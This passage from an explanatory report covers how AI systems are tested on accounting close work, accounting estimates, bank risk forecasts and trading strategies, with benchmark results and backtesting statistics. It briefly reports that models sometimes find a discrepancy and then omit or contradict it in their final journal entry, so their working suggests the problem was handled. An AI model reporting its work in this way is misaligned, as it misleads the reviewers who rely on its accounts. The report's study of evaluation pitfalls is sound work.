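He had asked for accrual accounting, which records income when the business earns it and costs when it incurs them, regardless of when payment is made. The reported profit of $14,905.74 equals the $14,000 the owners withdrew plus the $905.74 increase in cash, so it is exactly what cash accounting would give. This may well be right for such a simple business. But if customers had paid in December for subscriptions running into 2026, some of that money would belong in 2026 income, and the closing cash would still match.

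### Newer tests of month-end work

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader test. Accountants wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at month-end, such as reconciling two records or calculating an accrued expense. They also wrote pass-or-fail criteria for each answer, an average of 13.7 per task. Nine models attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4%. Muse Spark 1.1 got only 21.5% of tasks fully right in at least one of eight attempts, and no model got more than 2.6% fully right in all eight.

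Mercor, the company behind the test, adds in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. In one type of failure it describes, a model finds a discrepancy early on, then omits or contradicts it in the final journal entry. A reviewer who read only the model's working might conclude that the model had dealt with the problem. Mercor (2026) attributed 53 of 74 failures by the three best models to faulty reasoning, and the rest to missing information, poor planning or not following instructions.

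The low figure for eight correct attempts may partly reflect marking errors by the judge, another language model called DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Benchek and colleagues compared its decisions on 1,687 criteria with the majority view of three experts and found 97.1% agreement. Of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met, the judge wrongly rejected 21 (2.6%). If such errors fell at random, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would lose at least one of them about 30% of the time. A system that was right in all eight attempts would then get credit for all eight only about 5% of the time. The judge's errors probably recur on the same awkward criteria, so the real effect should be smaller. Still, a strict pass rule magnifies small scoring errors, so a firm that uses an AI judge in its own back-test should measure how often the judge rejects correct answers.

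The highest score has since risen to 71.5% of criteria on a later version of the leaderboard, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. That version has 100 tasks and averages four attempts per task instead of the original three, so part of the rise may come from the change in the test.

Software companies also publish results, but they deserve some caution because the companies sell products that compete with the models or build on them. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting software company Digits, reported in January that no general-purpose model exceeded 73% on accounting tasks. Digits later reported 81% for the best one, or 87% with extra tools and context. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.7 on classifying transactions and writing journal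 entries, but 50% on month-end close. That gap fits the rest of the evidence. Coding an invoice is a single decision, while closing a month combines many, and one error can spoil the result. A firm that wants a system to close its books therefore has to test it on whole closes.

### Estimates and their outcomes

Estimates such as allowances for unpaid debts, provisions for warranty claims and valuations of shares in unlisted companies have no single correct answer, so the tester has to compare them with later outcomes.

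Auditors do the same in the retrospective review that ISA 540 requires, asking why earlier estimates differed from actual outcomes. Under an older edition of the standard, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, the auditor can use the reasons to judge how effective management's estimating has been. According to ICAEW, the revised standard applies to accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2019. The IAASB, which writes the standard, opened a public consultation on how well it works, the *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026). In the United States, under the PCAOB's fraud standard, auditors should look back at the previous year's significant estimates for signs of management bias. Under both standards, the review is not meant to fault judgements that were reasonable given the information available at the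 time.

Suppose a company valued its shares in a private business at $100,000 on 31 December and sold them in April for $80,000. If the business lost its main customer in March, the lower price is not evidence that the December valuation was wrong. But if it lost the customer on 20 December and the company knew, the valuation was too high. *ISA 540* notes that a difference between outcome and estimate is particularly unlikely to indicate a misstatement when the estimate is a fair value, meaning what an asset would sell for on a given date. Testers checking an AI system's valuations should look for sales as close as possible to the valuation date and record what information was available by that date.

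With credit losses, a lender has many loans, so chance matters less, but it doesn't disappear. International accounting rules define an expected credit loss as an average of possible losses, weighted by their probability. Lenders commonly calculate it as

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

Suppose a lender has 1,000 loans of $10,000 each, with a 2% chance of default over the next year and a 40% loss on each default. It should expect 20 defaults, so it sets an allowance of 20 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $80,000. If 26 borrowers default, the loss is $104,000, or 30% more than the allowance. Yet if defaults are independent and the 2% estimate is exactly right, 26 or more will occur in about 11% of years.

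Defaults are not independent, because a recession affects many borrowers together. Suppose the 2% combines an 80% chance of a normal year, in which 1.5% of borrowers default, with a 20% chance of a recession, in which 4% do. Losses would be about $60,000 in a normal year and $160,000 in a recession. The correct allowance is still $80,000, even though losses are unlikely to equal that amount in either kind of year.

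A run of misses in the same direction is therefore not always a sign of a faulty estimate. If an estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, six misses in a given direction would be suspicious, because they would happen by chance only once in 64 tries. In the example, however, the correct allowance is too high in nearly every normal year. Six such years in a row have a 26% chance (0.8⁶), so a lender with six excessive allowances may have estimated correctly. Six allowances that were too low would be much stronger evidence of a fault.

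The tester can learn more from the same record by checking each part of the estimate separately. If a recession comes and 41 borrowers default, the result is far from the model's average forecast of 20 but close to the 40 it forecast for a recession. The share lost on default needs its own check, because errors can cancel. A forecast of 20 defaults costing $4,000 each and an outcome of 32 costing $2,500 each both total $80,000, although the model was wrong about both the number and the cost. These checks don't test the 20% chance of a recession, which is hard to test because even ten years of records would be expected to contain only about two recessions.

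Some outcomes also take years to arrive. Under US rules, lenders estimate losses over the whole life of a loan from the start, so nobody can fully check an estimate for a ten-year loan made in 2024 before 2034. Until then the tester can compare the defaults and recoveries to date with what the model predicted for that stage of the loan.

Provisions range from easily testable to untestable. A manufacturer that sells 50,000 kettles a year can compare its warranty provision with the claims that follow. A company facing a single lawsuit, with a 70% chance of having to pay $100,000, may reasonably provide for the full amount and then win the case. One such result is almost useless for judging the person or AI system that made the estimate.

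Where there are enough outcomes, it is useful to compare the system's estimates with the ones the firm booked. For example, the tester can take 200 overdue customer balances from last year, give the system the information the credit controller had on the closing date, and measure how far each set of estimates was from the cash that eventually arrived. An unexpected bankruptcy counts against both, so luck affects the comparison less than it affects either score. The controller's own actions can still distort the comparison. If the controller chased the customers who looked least likely to pay, some of them will have paid as a result, and the controller's estimates will look too pessimistic.

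## Finance: testing risk forecasts against losses

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies see their gains and losses every working day, so they can test forecasts much sooner than lenders whose loans take years to mature. Bank supervisors have relied on these daily results for about thirty years. The FDIC's *Risk-Based Capital Standards; Market Risk; Internal Models Backtesting* (1996), a proposal by US bank regulators, included a table for adjusting a bank's capital requirement according to its forecasting record over 250 trading days.

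The forecast is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. Banks commonly calculate it by applying each of the past 500 days' price changes to today's portfolio, sorting the 500 results, and taking roughly the fifth-largest loss. The test would be the same if a bank used a neural network instead, because it requires only the forecast and the loss that followed.

If the model's limit for Tuesday is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million that day, Tuesday is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

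### Measuring the loss

The bank has to measure its losses in a way that matches the forecast. The model estimates how much the positions held on Monday evening could lose on Tuesday, but the bank's actual result for Tuesday also includes that day's trades and fees. Suppose Monday's positions lose $11 million, against a limit of $10 million, while the bank earns $2 million in fees. Its overall loss is $9 million, so the fees hide an exception.

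The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to count exceptions, the days when its loss exceeded the forecast, in two ways. The first count uses the bank's actual loss, including the effect of trades made during the day. The second uses a hypothetical loss, calculated by repricing the previous evening's positions at the new day's prices. Both losses exclude fees and commissions, and the higher count determines the result. A day with no forecast or no recorded result also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its score by losing data. A firm testing an AI system could usefully copy that rule.

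### Zones and their effect on capital

The Basel Committee sorts the results into green, amber (yellow in older texts) and red zones. More exceptions mean a higher multiplier, which increases the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The US rule for national banks, in eCFR's *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013), uses the same boundaries without the colours.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Basel zone | Basel multiplier | US multiplier |
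|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 3.50 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 3.65 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 3.75 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The two sets of multipliers apply to different measures of risk, so 1.50 and 3.00 cannot be compared directly. In both sets, the fifth exception raises the multiplier by 13% and the tenth brings the total increase to 33%. If a US bank's value at risk, calculated over ten days as the rule requires, has averaged $20 million over the past 60 business days, this part of its capital requirement is $60 million with four exceptions, $68 million with five and $80 million with ten. Under the Basel standard, a supervisor may also forbid a bank in the red zone to use its model.

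The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the size of the increases. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the limit covers 98% of days, not 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the limit has to rise by about 13% to cover 99%, which matches the Basel increase for five exceptions. The same calculation gives 22% for seven exceptions and 33% for ten, also almost exactly the Basel figures. Real markets produce extreme losses more often than a normal distribution does, so these increases may be too small.

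Basel standards take effect only when a country writes them into its own rules. The US table above was still in force in August 2026. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes a March 2026 proposal that would move US banks away from internal models and towards standardised calculations. In the European Union, the revised Basel rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). Until the revised rules apply, the older EU rule adds between 0 and 1 to a multiplier of at least 3, much as the US rule does. The UK expects to apply the new rules on internal models from 2028. The new rules may not affect many trading desks. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk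 managers expect planned reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly.

Supervisors also have some discretion over which exceptions count. The European Banking Authority's *Final draft RTS on Backtesting and PLA requirements* (2020) notes that poor model quality is only one possible explanation for an exception. After the burst of exceptions in March 2020, an EU amendment, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020), let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model. This is reasonable when a pandemic caused the exceptions, but it brings judgement back into a test whose main strength is its fixed rule. A tester who allows such exclusions should decide beforehand who will approve them and report the score with and without them.

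### Kupiec's test

The Basel boundaries in the table apply to a limit that losses should exceed on 1% of days, tested over 250 days. In 1995 Paul Kupiec, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, published a test that works for other rates and other numbers of days. It compares how probable the observed exceptions would be at the forecast rate with how probable they would be at the rate that actually occurred. For x exceptions in n days and a forecast rate p, the statistic is

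LR = −2 ln [ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ / ( (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ ) ]

If the observed rate x/n equals p, the fraction is 1 and LR is zero. LR grows as the observed rate moves away from p in either direction. When the forecast rate is correct and the sample is large, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a tester using the 5% significance level rejects any model with a higher LR.

With 6 exceptions in 250 days, the observed rate is 2.4%. Rearranging the formula gives

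LR = 2 × [6 × ln(0.024/0.01) + 244 × ln(0.976/0.99)] = 2 × (5.253 − 3.475) ≈ 3.6

This is below 3.84, so the model passes. Seven exceptions give about 5.5, so a model with seven fails.

A model with no exceptions also fails, with a statistic of 5.0, because its limit appears too high. Basel's green zone includes zero exceptions because supervisors mainly worry about banks that hold too little capital. A bank may care about both errors, since an excessive limit ties up money. Anyone adapting the test to another field has to decide whether overly cautious forecasts should fail.

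The 5% figure is only approximate for a sample this small. The Basel Committee calculates that an accurate model has an 8.1% chance of no exceptions in 250 days and a 1.4% chance of seven or more. Kupiec's test rejects the model in both cases, so it rejects an accurate model about 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the nominal rate, and mostly for having too few exceptions.

### How many bad models pass

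Even with a year of daily results, the test depends on a handful of exceptions. The table below uses the Basel Committee's published probabilities to show how often models with different true exception rates would get each result, assuming that exceptions are independent.

| True exception rate | Green zone (0–4) | Passes Kupiec's test (1–6) | Red zone (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89% | 91% | 0.03% |
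| 2% | 44% | 76% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 37% | 22% |
| 4% | 3% | 12% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 81% |

If losses exceed a model's limit on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate, the model still stays in the green zone 44% of the time and passes Kupiec's test 76% of the time. A stricter boundary would catch more such models but would also penalise a larger number of accurate ones. An accurate model already leaves the green zone in about one year out of nine. The Basel Committee concludes that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so it includes an amber zone, where the bank can present other evidence about its model.

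If losses follow a normal distribution, a limit that they exceed on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate, is only about 12% too low. A limit that they exceed on 5% of days is about 29% too low, and a model that sets such limits almost never stays in the green zone. One year of results is therefore usually enough to expose a large underestimate of risk, but often not a modest one. With fatter tails, the same exception rates can mean larger shortfalls in the limit.

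More data makes Kupiec's test better at rejecting inaccurate models. Over 1,000 trading days, the test accepts between 5 and 16 exceptions, and a model with a true exception rate of 2% passes only about 22% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and a bank that has changed its model or its business in that time will be testing a model or business it no longer has.

The Basel limits for individual trading desks are looser. A desk must switch to the standardised calculation if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99% level and 6.25 at the 97.5% level. The Basel Committee's probabilities imply that a desk with four times the expected exception rate at the 99% level would still stay within the limit of 12 about 80% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence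 that the desk's model is accurate.

Desks must also pass a check for errors in how the risk model values their positions. Each day, the bank calculates the desk's profit from actual price changes twice, once with the risk model and once with the full pricing system its traders use. If the results differ too much over 250 days, the model may be leaving out something that affects prices. The check can reveal a fault even in a year without large losses. But the European Commission found that several desks had difficulty passing for reasons not necessarily linked to faulty models, and it has relaxed the rule so that the check serves only as a monitoring tool until the end of 2029.

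### Exceptions that cluster

A model can have an acceptable number of exceptions and still underestimate risk in turbulent markets. Suppose a bank sets its limit at $10 million for the whole year, based on average conditions. Markets are calm for most of the year, and losses stay far below the limit. Then prices start to swing, and losses exceed the limit on four consecutive days. Four exceptions in 250 days keep the model in the green zone, and Kupiec's statistic is only 0.8. But the limit was too high in the calm months and much too low in the turbulent week. A better model would have raised it after the first bad day or two.

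Peter Christoffersen published a test for this in 1998. It compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after an ordinary day. If the model adjusts properly to conditions, the two should be equal. In the example, there are 249 pairs of consecutive days:

| | Next day ordinary | Next day an exception |
|---|---|---|
| After an ordinary day | 244 | 1 |
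| After an exception | 1 | 3 |

The day after an exception was another exception three times out of four, but the day after an ordinary day was an exception only once in 245. To calculate the statistic, the tester works out the probability of the whole sequence twice, first with a single rate for all days (4/249) and then with separate rates for days that follow an ordinary day (1/245) and days that follow an exception (3/4). The statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities. Here it is 23.5, far above the same threshold of 3.84, so the model fails. If the four exceptions had fallen in different months, the statistic would have been 0.1.

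The tester can also sum the Kupiec and Christoffersen statistics to check the number and timing of exceptions together. The threshold for the sum is 5.99 at the 5% significance level.

Christoffersen's test checks only whether an exception on one trading day changes the chance of an exception on the next. If the four exceptions fell on a Monday, Wednesday, Friday and the following Tuesday, no two would be on consecutive trading days. The statistic would again be 0.1, even though all four fell within seven trading days. A tester should therefore also plot the exceptions on a calendar or use a test based on the number of days between them.

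Clustering matters even more because, under the US rule, banks back-test a one-day limit but calculate capital from a ten-day one. The Basel Committee argues that longer tests are hard to interpret because a bank's positions can change a great deal over several days. Banks may convert a one-day limit into a ten-day one, for example by multiplying it by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This conversion assumes one day's result does not affect the next. If losses tend to continue for several days, the ten-day limit can be too low even when the one-day limit is accurate.

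### The size of the losses

If the limit is $10 million, an exception count treats a loss of $11 million the same as one of $50 million. Expected shortfall accounts for size because it is the average loss on the days beyond the limit. The revised Basel rules calculate capital from expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which covers the worst 2.5% of days, but their back-test still counts exceptions to value at risk.

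Expected shortfall is harder to test than value at risk. A year contains only about six trading days with losses beyond a 97.5% limit, and one very large loss can dominate their average. The tester also needs to know how much that average would vary by chance if the model were right. This depends on the shape of the distribution of extreme losses, where data is scarcest. A count of the days beyond the limit is easier to test because its chance variation follows the binomial distribution, whatever the losses look like. Comparing models is also awkward, because no scoring rule reliably favours the best forecast of expected shortfall on its own. Such rules exist for value at risk, and for the two forecasts together.

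Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely, of the financial data company MSCI, proposed a widely used test in 2014. For each day on which the loss exceeds the value-at-risk limit, the tester divides the loss by that day's forecast of expected shortfall. The statistic is

Z = 1 − (sum of these ratios) / (n × 0.025)

An accurate model gives a Z of zero on average, while a negative value suggests that the model underestimates risk. Suppose a bank forecasts a value at risk of $10 million and an expected shortfall of $12 million every day for 250 days. It then has seven exceptions, close to the expected 6.25, with an average loss of $20 million. The ratio of loss to expected shortfall on those days averages 20/12, or 1.67, so Z is 1 − (7 × 1.67)/6.25, or about −0.87. Acerbi and Székely found that a threshold of about −0.7 for a 5% significance level works for a range of plausible loss distributions, so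 this model fails, although its exception count easily passes Kupiec's test.

Z combines the number of losses with their size, so a low value doesn't show which of the two was forecast wrongly. The tester should report the exception count alongside Z.

### AI outputs that can be tested this way

Value at risk suits this kind of testing because each forecast is a number that a fixed rule can compare with the next day's outcome. The bank records each forecast before the outcome exists, so the routine supervisory back-test is in effect a forward test, and later information cannot leak into the forecasts. A firm that tests a new AI system on last year's prices does not have that protection.

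A forecast can have a perfect exception record and still be useless. Suppose a system sets the limit at $1 trillion on 99 days out of 100, chosen at random, and at minus $1 trillion on the remaining day. Its exceptions will occur on 1% of days without clustering, so it should pass both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests, but its limits contain no information about risk. Testers can detect such a system by adding a score that penalises limits for being far from the actual loss. The usual penalty for a 99% limit is 0.99 for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the limit and 0.01 for every dollar by which it falls short. With a limit of $10 million, the penalty is $4.95 million for a loss of $15 million and $80,000 for a loss of $2 million. A bank should pay for an AI system only if the system's average penalty is lower than that of a simple calculation from past prices.

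Kupiec's test can also check default probabilities, with loans in place of days. If a system gives each of 1,000 loans a 2% chance of default within a year, it passes with 29 defaults and fails with 30. But the test assumes that defaults are independent, so a sound forecast can fail it in a recession. One year of loan data is better evidence of how well the system ranks borrowers, that is, whether those it rated as risky defaulted more often than those it rated as safe.

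A bank can test fraud scores more often, because it processes many payments a day and customers usually report fraud within weeks. If the system gives 20,000 payments a fraud probability of 0.5% each, the bank should expect about 100 frauds among them. It should test high and low scores separately, since errors in one group can offset errors in the other. The bank may never learn whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent. It can let a small random sample of low-value suspicious payments through and record which turn out to be fraudulent, though this allows some fraud.

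A language model's warning of "elevated market risk" is too vague to test against losses. The firm can get a testable forecast by requiring a number and a date, such as the probability that the portfolio will lose more than $10 million by Friday, and storing the answer before the market opens.

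## Finance: trading strategies and the best of many trials

A trading strategy is a set of rules, or a program, for choosing what to buy and sell. To back-test one, the tester replays past prices and news, lets the strategy trade on what was known each day, and adds up the gains and losses. The strategy's score is the profit it would have made. There is no reference result to compare this score with, whereas a risk forecast has a stated exception rate to meet. A strategy with no skill can show a profit because it was lucky, because it held shares while the market rose, because the test gave it news too early, or because the tester left out trading costs.

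### The Sharpe ratio

Investors usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above cash by the volatility, or standard deviation, of the returns:

Sharpe ratio = (average annual return − return on cash) / annual volatility

If a strategy returns 12% a year with a volatility of 16% while cash pays 4%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. The US share market has averaged roughly 0.4 over the long run.

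A Sharpe ratio from a short test is imprecise. If daily returns are independent, its standard error is about 1/√T, where T is the length of the test in years. A one-year test therefore has a standard error of about 1, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero will score above 1 about 16% of the time. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns for its expected score to be two standard errors above zero, since the standard error is then 0.25.

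### The best score among strategies with no skill

Suppose a firm tests 100 independent strategies on one year of data each, and every one has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each measured Sharpe ratio is then a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one measured ratio falls below x, the chance that all 100 do is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half when x is 2.46, so the best of the 100 will be above 2.46 half the time.

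The average of the best score is slightly higher. For N independent strategies whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, it is approximately

expected best ≈ σ × [ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. With N = 100 and σ = 1, this gives 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680, or about 2.5. At a volatility of 16%, a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 means beating cash by 40 percentage points in a year. The firm would probably launch that strategy, and its expected return above cash is zero.

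| Strategies tested | Expected best, one-year test | Five-year test | Ten-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Longer tests reduce the problem, but researchers can easily run far more than 1,000 trials. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a common rule that trades when a short-term average price crosses a long-term one. Even the simplest version has at least five settings, which makes billions of combinations across thousands of securities.

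In 2016 researchers at Quantopian, a website (since closed) where people wrote and tested trading programs, compared the back-tests of 888 programs with at least six months of later performance. The Sharpe ratio in the back-test explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Noise in the later results partly explains this weak relationship, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. But the more back-tests a user had run on a program, the further its later results fell short of the back-test. Selection bias would produce that pattern, and the noise doesn't explain it.

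### Correcting a score for the number of trials

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a statistic that adjusts for selection and for non-normal returns. The tester calculates it in three steps.

1. Count the independent trials, N, and calculate the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Put both into the formula above to find SR₀, the score that the best of N strategies would reach by luck.
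3. Compare the reported Sharpe ratio, SR, with SR₀:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Here n is the number of daily returns. Both ratios are daily, so the tester divides annual ratios by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis is higher when extreme days are more common, and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

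Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 250 days, and the 100 annual ratios have a standard deviation of 1. The best strategy's daily ratio is 0.190 and the daily threshold is 0.160. With normally distributed returns, its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.68. If the firm had tested only this strategy, the threshold would be zero and the deflated ratio would be above 0.99. To reach 0.95 as the best of 100, the strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.2.

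A value of 0.68 for this statistic means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would score below 3.0 about 68% of the time. A course chapter, *Backtesting and Validation*, loosely describes the statistic as a selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill, but that probability also depends on how common skill was among the strategies the firm tried. Harvey (2013) describes a related correction, a "haircut" that reduces a reported Sharpe ratio to allow for multiple tests.

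Counting the trials is often the hardest step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, consider a researcher who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times. The researcher chooses from 12 options when picking the combination with the best average, but from up to 60 when picking the best single run. In a one-year test with independent options, the luck threshold is about 1.7 for 12 options and 2.3 for 60. Similar prompts often produce similar trades, so the effective number of options may be much smaller than the count, and estimating it takes judgement.

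### The probability of backtest overfitting

With the daily returns of every configuration, the tester can measure how well past rankings hold in other data. Bailey and colleagues define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the configuration that scores best in the data used for selection ranks below the median in the remaining data. They estimate it as follows.

1. Arrange the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per configuration.
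2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks. The default in fynance's *pbo*, a software function for this calculation, is 16.
3. Use half the blocks for selection and the other half for testing, and repeat for every possible division. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 divisions.
4. For each division, find the configuration with the best score in the selection half and record its rank in the testing half.
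5. Calculate the share of divisions in which this configuration ranked below the median.

If all the configurations are independent noise, the winner of one half is equally likely to rank above or below the median in the other, so the result is around 50%. If one configuration is much better than the rest, it usually wins both halves and the result is close to zero. According to *Backtesting and Validation*, Bailey and colleagues proposed rejecting a strategy when the result exceeds 5%.

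This statistic measures how configurations rank against each other, so it doesn't show whether they are profitable. A hundred nearly identical prompts could all make money and still give a result of 50%, because choosing among them makes no difference. The result can also be low when the best configuration loses money but loses less than the others. Testers should therefore report the returns alongside it.

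Reserving some data for a final test works less well for trading strategies than for invoices. Bailey and colleagues point out that market history is public. A researcher designing a strategy today already knows that shares crashed in March 2020 and recovered, even if the tuning data leaves out that year. Bailey and colleagues also cite advice not to reserve data from samples of fewer than 1,000 observations, and a strategy that trades weekly takes about 20 years to produce that many.

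### Ninety-one runs of AI traders

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduces rta-bench-1, a back-test of language models as stock traders. It covers the US market's rise from 2 January to 11 November 2026, its fall in 2022, and its crash and rebound in 2020. After every fifth trading day, a model received a list of its current holdings, along with prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies, and replied with orders. The simulator filled these at the next day's opening price and deducted costs. Models could hold up to ten stocks and could not bet on falling prices.

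Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. These are small and mid-size models, so stronger ones might do better. Wang used real names and dates in some of the 91 runs and disguised them in others, in case a model had memorized past prices. The table shows results for the disguised runs and, for comparison, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The trend-following rule uses only moving averages of prices.

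| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return of each model, lowest to highest | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| SPY | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Average share of the models' money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

All six models beat the index in 2022. A vendor could advertise that result, but a portfolio that is half cash loses only about half as much as the index when the market falls. The models also didn't move into cash at the right times. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

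To separate stock-picking from exposure, Wang fitted this equation to each run's daily returns:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The four factors are the returns from holding the market and from favouring small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The b coefficients measure how closely the agent's returns followed each factor. Alpha is the return that the factors do not explain, which could reflect skill in choosing stocks.

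None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run is a weak test. The typical standard error of alpha was 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. The average alpha across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the true average is unlikely to be much above zero. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return, measured by summing the absolute values of its parts.

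The runs also contained 9,101 buy and sell decisions, which allow a test with more data. Wang compared each decision with the same decision applied to random stocks from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. There were more runs than expected near both the top and the bottom. The result covers general-purpose models working from public prices and headlines with a single prompt, not agents given private data or a signal that someone has already tested.

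When two runs of the same model differed only in the random seed, which set the disguised names, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by about as much, 5.4 points, although some of those repeats used slightly different code. By comparison, the best model's average return in 2026 was only 8.7 points higher than the worst model's. A developer who runs an agent ten times and publishes the best result can therefore gain several points without changing the agent.

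### News that arrives too early

Many back-tests match headlines to share prices by calendar date. If a company announces good results at 16:05, the back-test pairs the headline with that day's 16:00 closing price. The simulated strategy can then use the news to buy at a price set five minutes before the announcement.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock after a headline about better-than-expected earnings or a raised forecast, and bets against it after the opposite. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade ($32 on $10,000) when it matched headlines by date and traded at closing prices. It lost 6.7 basis points ($6.70) when it received each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on those headlines appeared to earn 103.0 basis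 points each when matched by date, but lost 8.3 in the correct order.

This profit depends on trading at the old price. When Wang gave two of the AI models the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next opening price, their returns did not improve. The same two models did about as well without any headlines. Across 18 pairs of runs, removing the news changed the return by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7).

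A tester can check for this kind of temporal leakage without calling the model again. Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then rebuilt the inputs that the model had received up to that day. If any input changed, it contained later information. Wang then planted 48 leaks to test the check. The check found 36 when the chosen days were at fixed points in each period. The 12 it missed affected inputs for only one day at a time, and none of the fixed points in 2026 fell on a day when the agent made a decision. When Wang used decision days instead, the check found all 48.

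### Surviving companies, costs and longer tests

The choice of companies in a back-test can also rely on later information. Wang's 56 stocks are among today's largest US companies. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, but nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies would be on the list. Testing only companies that went on to survive or prosper creates survivorship bias. To avoid it, the tester has to choose from the companies listed at the time, including those that later failed.

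*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a back-test called FINSABER that does this. It covers 2004 to 2024, uses the S&P 500's membership at the start of each test window, and charges commissions. The researchers tested two published AI traders, FinMem and FinAgent, with GPT-4o-generation models.

The FinMem paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla shares over about six months in 2022 and 2023. When Li and colleagues re-ran the agent on the same dates, they got 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Earlier studies had not stated their exact costs and cash rates, so the re-run could not fully match the original. The original figure was weak evidence anyway, because the 95% interval around a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 over six months runs from about −0.1 to 5.4, even before allowing for selection.

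In the longer test, with stocks chosen at random, holding the stocks gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. When the tester chose stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for holding the same stocks, but its Sharpe ratio was lower and its alpha of 6.6% was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The models' training data probably covered much of the test period, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

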